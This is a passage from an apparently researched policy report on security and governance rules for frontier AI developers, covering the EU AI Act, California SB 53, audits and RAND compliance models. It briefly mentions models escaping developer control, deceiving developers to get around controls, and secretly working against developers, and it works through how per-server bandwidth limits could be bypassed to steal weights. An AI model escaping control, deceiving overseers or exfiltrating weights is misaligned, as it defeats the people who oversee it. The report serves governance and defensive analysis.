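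*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic started a program in October with 11 firms to bring Claude to defenders of operational technology. The program could reach utilities that would never apply for a model themselves. How much it helps will depend on whether the firms serve small utilities at affordable prices and whether equipment makers fix the flaws the firms find.

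Small open-source projects have other options. A maintainer can apply for Defense Access as an individual, but needs a paid plan and must reveal their identity, which some volunteers prefer not to do. Daybreak also excludes people under 18 and isn't available in every region. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. The credits pay for using the model but not for the hours a maintainer spends checking its work. Anthropic's new scanner, which Kovacs also covered, sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, so maintainers who can check the reports will hear about flaws sooner.

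### The case for narrower and wider access

The best argument for narrow access is that a developer can always admit more people later but can't undo an attack. Even a four-month lead may give a substation's operator time to restrict its network. A developer can also watch 200 organizations much more closely than several million users.

Advocates of wider access can argue that most vulnerable software belongs to people who are not among the partners an AI company selects. A volunteer who maintains a medical-imaging library may protect more hospitals with one fix than a large company does with fifty fixes to its own products. Restricting access also lets an AI company choose which security firms get the best tools, and so influence which of them win customers.

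Both sides have to consider what a rejected attacker would use instead. If 20 of 10,000 applicants are attackers, a check that rejects 90% of attackers and 5% of defenders will admit 2 attackers and turn away 499 defenders. The check may be worthwhile if the 18 rejected attackers are left with a much weaker model, but it achieves almost nothing if they can download one that is just as good.

The case for wide access is therefore strongest for finding, confirming and fixing flaws, because open-weight models already do these tasks well and defenders need the most help with them. Developers should give priority to companies that make controllers and medical software, and to the maintainers of the libraries those products use. Narrow access makes more sense for building exploits against well-defended systems, as long as the restricted model is clearly better at this than any model an attacker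 can download. Developers should review that comparison every few months. They could also publish how many accounts they suspend in each access tier and why, which would give outsiders some evidence of whether the checks work.

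## Which security rules apply to frontier developers, and who checks compliance?

Developers still make most decisions about weight protection, containment and access themselves. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to protect their models or to write and follow a security plan. These laws mostly let each company choose how strong its protection should be. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits, but only from 2028.

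### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these developers to report serious incidents without undue delay and to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, though the Act doesn't define "adequate".

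The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. A signatory can therefore leave out state agencies if it doesn't expect them to attack, though that would be hard to justify for a model that writes browser exploits. A draft of the Code used RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version doesn't use RAND's levels.

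The Code also lists security measures, such as encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every device that stores them, and hiring outsiders to review security. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than another whose weights anyone can download.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

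California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The framework describes how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

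| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main group covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as in California |
| Security duty | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | Publish and follow a plan that covers unreleased weights | Publish and follow a similar plan |
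| Deadline for incident reports | No fixed deadline in the Act; 5 days under the Code for stolen weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

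California's reporting duty is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights, or a model's escape from its developer's control, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A spy could therefore steal a developer's best model without the developer having to report it under that heading. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights is much more useful, because a warning that comes after someone has been injured is too late to help a substation's operator prepare.

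SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, but must first learn of the violation. Employees could report it, and the law protects those who report serious dangers. Illinois's annual audits could also reveal violations, if the auditors can see enough to compare the framework with what the company does.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

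On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public at large, through poorly secured testing, and of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. He also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

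OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards.

General laws like these can cover conduct that nobody foresaw when writing an AI law, and giving up profits could cost a developer far more than SB 53's fines. But such a suit comes after the damage, and other developers won't learn from it what protection is enough until a court rules or the parties settle. If the state can sue over a broken promise, a cautious company's lawyers may also advise it to promise less. SB 53 creates the same incentive, because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. A legal minimum for the framework's content would reduce this problem.

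### Federal policy and the White House accord

Congress has not passed a law on the security of frontier models. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Görgen (2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*) criticizes the accord for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. The accord has had some effect, though. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organizations access to its internal models and said this supported its commitments under the accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

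The government has also restricted models without publishing the standard they must meet. In June, an executive order set up a nominally voluntary testing program. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staff member, argues that the program became a licensing system in practice. The government had Anthropic's Fable model withdrawn from the public and apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies, but nobody knew what a developer had to do to gain approval. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that in August the administration refused to publish its framework for frontier access. While the standard is secret, companies can't design their security to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it fairly.

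The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which could have prevented other states from copying Illinois's audits.

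On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released an outline of a revised version. It would override state laws that give less protection and keep those that give more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The full text had not come out by the end of November. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which probably improves the revised version's prospects.

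Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a provision that would override state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in that time. A single national rule would spare companies from following dozens of different state rules, but its requirements would have to be quick to update.

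### Technical standards from NIST and ETSI

SP 800-218A (2024) extends NIST's guidance on secure software development to AI. It tells developers to protect weights from unauthorized access and changes, and suggests measures such as encryption and approval by more than one person. In 2025, NIST began adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue, the basis for the SL5 Standard, to AI systems.

EN 304 223 (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to retirement. Both a hospital running a small diagnostic model and a frontier developer can follow it, so it is a sensible baseline, but it is not a plan for stopping a state agency from stealing a model worth billions.

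Neither document binds anyone unless a law, regulator or contract requires compliance. They are still useful to lawmakers, who can refer to a technical standard and let specialists revise it. A good standard also gives auditors more precise criteria than a general requirement for "adequate" security.

### RAND's four compliance models

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that an effective system needs a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and penalties. If one of these is weak, more companies leave gaps in their security. They then described four governance models for frontier AI.

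| Model | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates an agency that inspects developers of high-risk models and can suspend their operations | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers pass an outside audit before they can sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
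| Industry certification | A consortium sets the rules and lists certified companies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Government shares intelligence and offers test attacks and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements by Mitch and colleagues, since nobody has tried all four models on AI companies. Current US policy is closest to the last model, and state laws add penalties for broken promises.

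Under the first model, a developer would register its AI model and assess its own security. The agency would assign the AI model to a risk tier, review the developer's security plan and inspect its sites. Government specialists would also attack the developer's systems to test them. Mitch and colleagues expect only this first model to set requirements strong enough to defend against states.

It would also depend most on the government's expertise. Hyperdimensional's commentary claims that the administration dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that much of the staff was reportedly under a stop-work order in the spring. An agency in that condition couldn't judge a complicated security plan, however much legal power it had.

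Authorization for federal use could start sooner because it relies on purchasing rules and wouldn't need a new law, but a developer could avoid the requirements by giving up federal sales. A company that mainly uses its best model for its own research might do so, and a state would most want to steal that kind of model.

A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is close to RAND's first model. NIST, the national laboratories and the security agencies would define hazard levels for AI within six months and set safeguards for each, much as the government does for nuclear facilities. Examiners would work inside the companies. Having the government define the levels would correct a weakness of the present rules, which leave the thresholds to developers. The EU's Code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, while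 SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds. The six-month deadline is very short, though, given how much RAND's experts disagreed about the highest security levels.

### Audits by independent specialists

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The audit would cover the whole company, because even a secure model can leak through a careless contractor or an unsafe internal test. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies and could gain business from such audits.

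Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how secure the company is. At AAL-1, roughly the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they get more confidential information and a broader view of the company. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

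Audit results also go out of date. An auditor may find in March that only 40 people can access the weights, but a new partnership in April could give 200 more people access. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Serious incidents and major releases would trigger new reviews, and software would monitor settings that change often.

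OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire provide some of this access. Depending on the project, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and talk to the staff responsible. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developer. None of the projects ITPro describes tests whether a thief could copy the weights. The access also creates a risk, because a thief could target an outside evaluator that has a model's files or source code.

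The company being audited usually pays the auditor, who may worry about losing the contract after a harsh report. To reduce this conflict of interest, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, as the US has for accounting firms.

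### OpenAI's blueprint

On 21 October, OpenAI published a proposal for cybersecurity rules, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It calls on governments to require model developers, inference providers (companies that host and run models), deployers and users to secure the systems they control. It also asks governments to strengthen public institutions and help defenders get advanced AI. OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary advantage and should use it before strong hacking capabilities become widely available.

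Dividing the duties this way makes sense because each group can prevent different failures. Suppose a waterworks uses an AI agent to check its pumping station's software. The developer can protect the original weights, but a hosting company may hold a copy on its own servers. The company that sells the agent controls the accounts and can detect a stolen login. The waterworks decides whether the agent can only read the code or can also send commands to the pumps. A law that covered only the developer would miss the risks that the other three control.

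Rules for inference providers could also apply to open-weight models. Nobody can secure weights that are already public, but a government could require a large hosting company to investigate signs of an attack by one of its customers. Such a requirement wouldn't stop someone who runs the model on private computers.

The main risk in this division is that a developer could blame its customers for its own mistakes. A waterworks with two technicians can turn on two-step login and limit an agent's permissions, but it can't find a hidden flaw in the model or in the seller's cloud system. Its duties should cover only what it can control.

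### Testing one requirement in two ways

A security rule can require an outcome, such as stopping a certain class of attacker, or list the controls that a company must have. To prevent someone from copying a model's weights over the network, a regulator could write a control rule that bars any server holding the weights from sending out more than 1 megabit per second. An outcome rule could require that RAND's OC3 attacker, such as a criminal group with ten people, several months and $1 million, be unable to steal the weights.

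An auditor can check the control in an afternoon. She picks servers from the company's register and tries to send a 1-gigabyte test file from each. At the permitted speed, the transfer should take about 2 hours and 13 minutes:

8 × 10⁹ bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

If the file arrives in ten seconds, the company has failed the test. The auditor can also check the logs to see whether anyone has raised the limit since her last visit. Another auditor would get the same result, and the company knows in advance what it has to do.

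But the company can pass this test and still have its model stolen. Copying a 2-terabyte model at this speed takes 185 days from a single server. If 100 servers each hold a full copy, a thief who controls all of them can copy a different hundredth from each and finish in less than two days. The test also doesn't cover a server that someone forgot to register, or an employee who walks out with a disk.

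To check the outcome rule, the auditor would give ten skilled testers $1 million and several months to steal a decoy file stored the same way as the model weights. The testers could look for the forgotten server or try to trick an employee. If they get the file, the company has clearly failed.

If they don't, the result is much less certain. A company that real criminals would have a 20% chance of robbing would still pass the test 80% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%, the testers would have to fail in 29 independent attempts:

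0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

The tests would cost $29 million, and the developer would probably have changed its systems before they ended. An auditor therefore can't certify that a developer will stop every attacker of a given class, but can verify that it has particular protections and report how far a skilled team got in trying to bypass them.

The best rule would combine a security goal with specific controls. A regulator would name the class of attacker to be stopped and require a few basic controls, and the developer would explain in writing how its full set of protections stops that attacker. The auditor would check the controls and look for ways around them. The EU's Code already combines goals with controls, but it lets the signatory choose the goal. RAND's model for government-enforced standards also uses both.

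### Objections to stricter rules

Critics of compliance systems often complain that companies produce paperwork instead of improving security. The server limit shows how this can happen even when everyone is honest. Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Surprise tests and letting auditors follow up on anything suspicious help prevent this. A regulator can also compare audit reports with later incidents and stop accepting auditors who keep missing serious problems.

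Secrecy is a more difficult problem because a full audit report would show thieves where to attack. SB 53 lets developers remove security details and trade secrets from their published frameworks if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and publishing a summary. The summary could include the auditor's name, the date, the class of attacker considered and the number of serious problems still open without helping thieves choose a target. The public would learn much more from this than from a statement that security is "adequate".

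Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned at the December debate that conflicting state rules would be especially costly for smaller businesses. That objection is reasonable for broad AI laws but weak for rules that start at 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching that threshold costs about $140 million, and a company that can spend that much can also afford an audit. Compliance costs matter more for OpenAI's proposed duties, because deployers and users include very small organizations. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and capacity, which would let a small deployer do less than a frontier developer.

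Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a future model could write dangerous exploits and still fall below a threshold as high as 10²⁶ operations. Regulators should be able to add a model to the covered group based on its test results.

The companies also help write the rules that will bind them. OpenAI's proposal may be sensible, but OpenAI benefits if the law requires what it already does and rivals have to catch up. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making the important decisions in private without political accountability, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. But few people outside these companies know how to secure a large training cluster, and Mitch and colleagues expect industry involvement to make the requirements more practical.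 Engineers from the companies can advise on which controls work and what they cost. Legislators or a public agency should decide which attackers a developer must be able to stop, because that depends on how much risk the public should bear.
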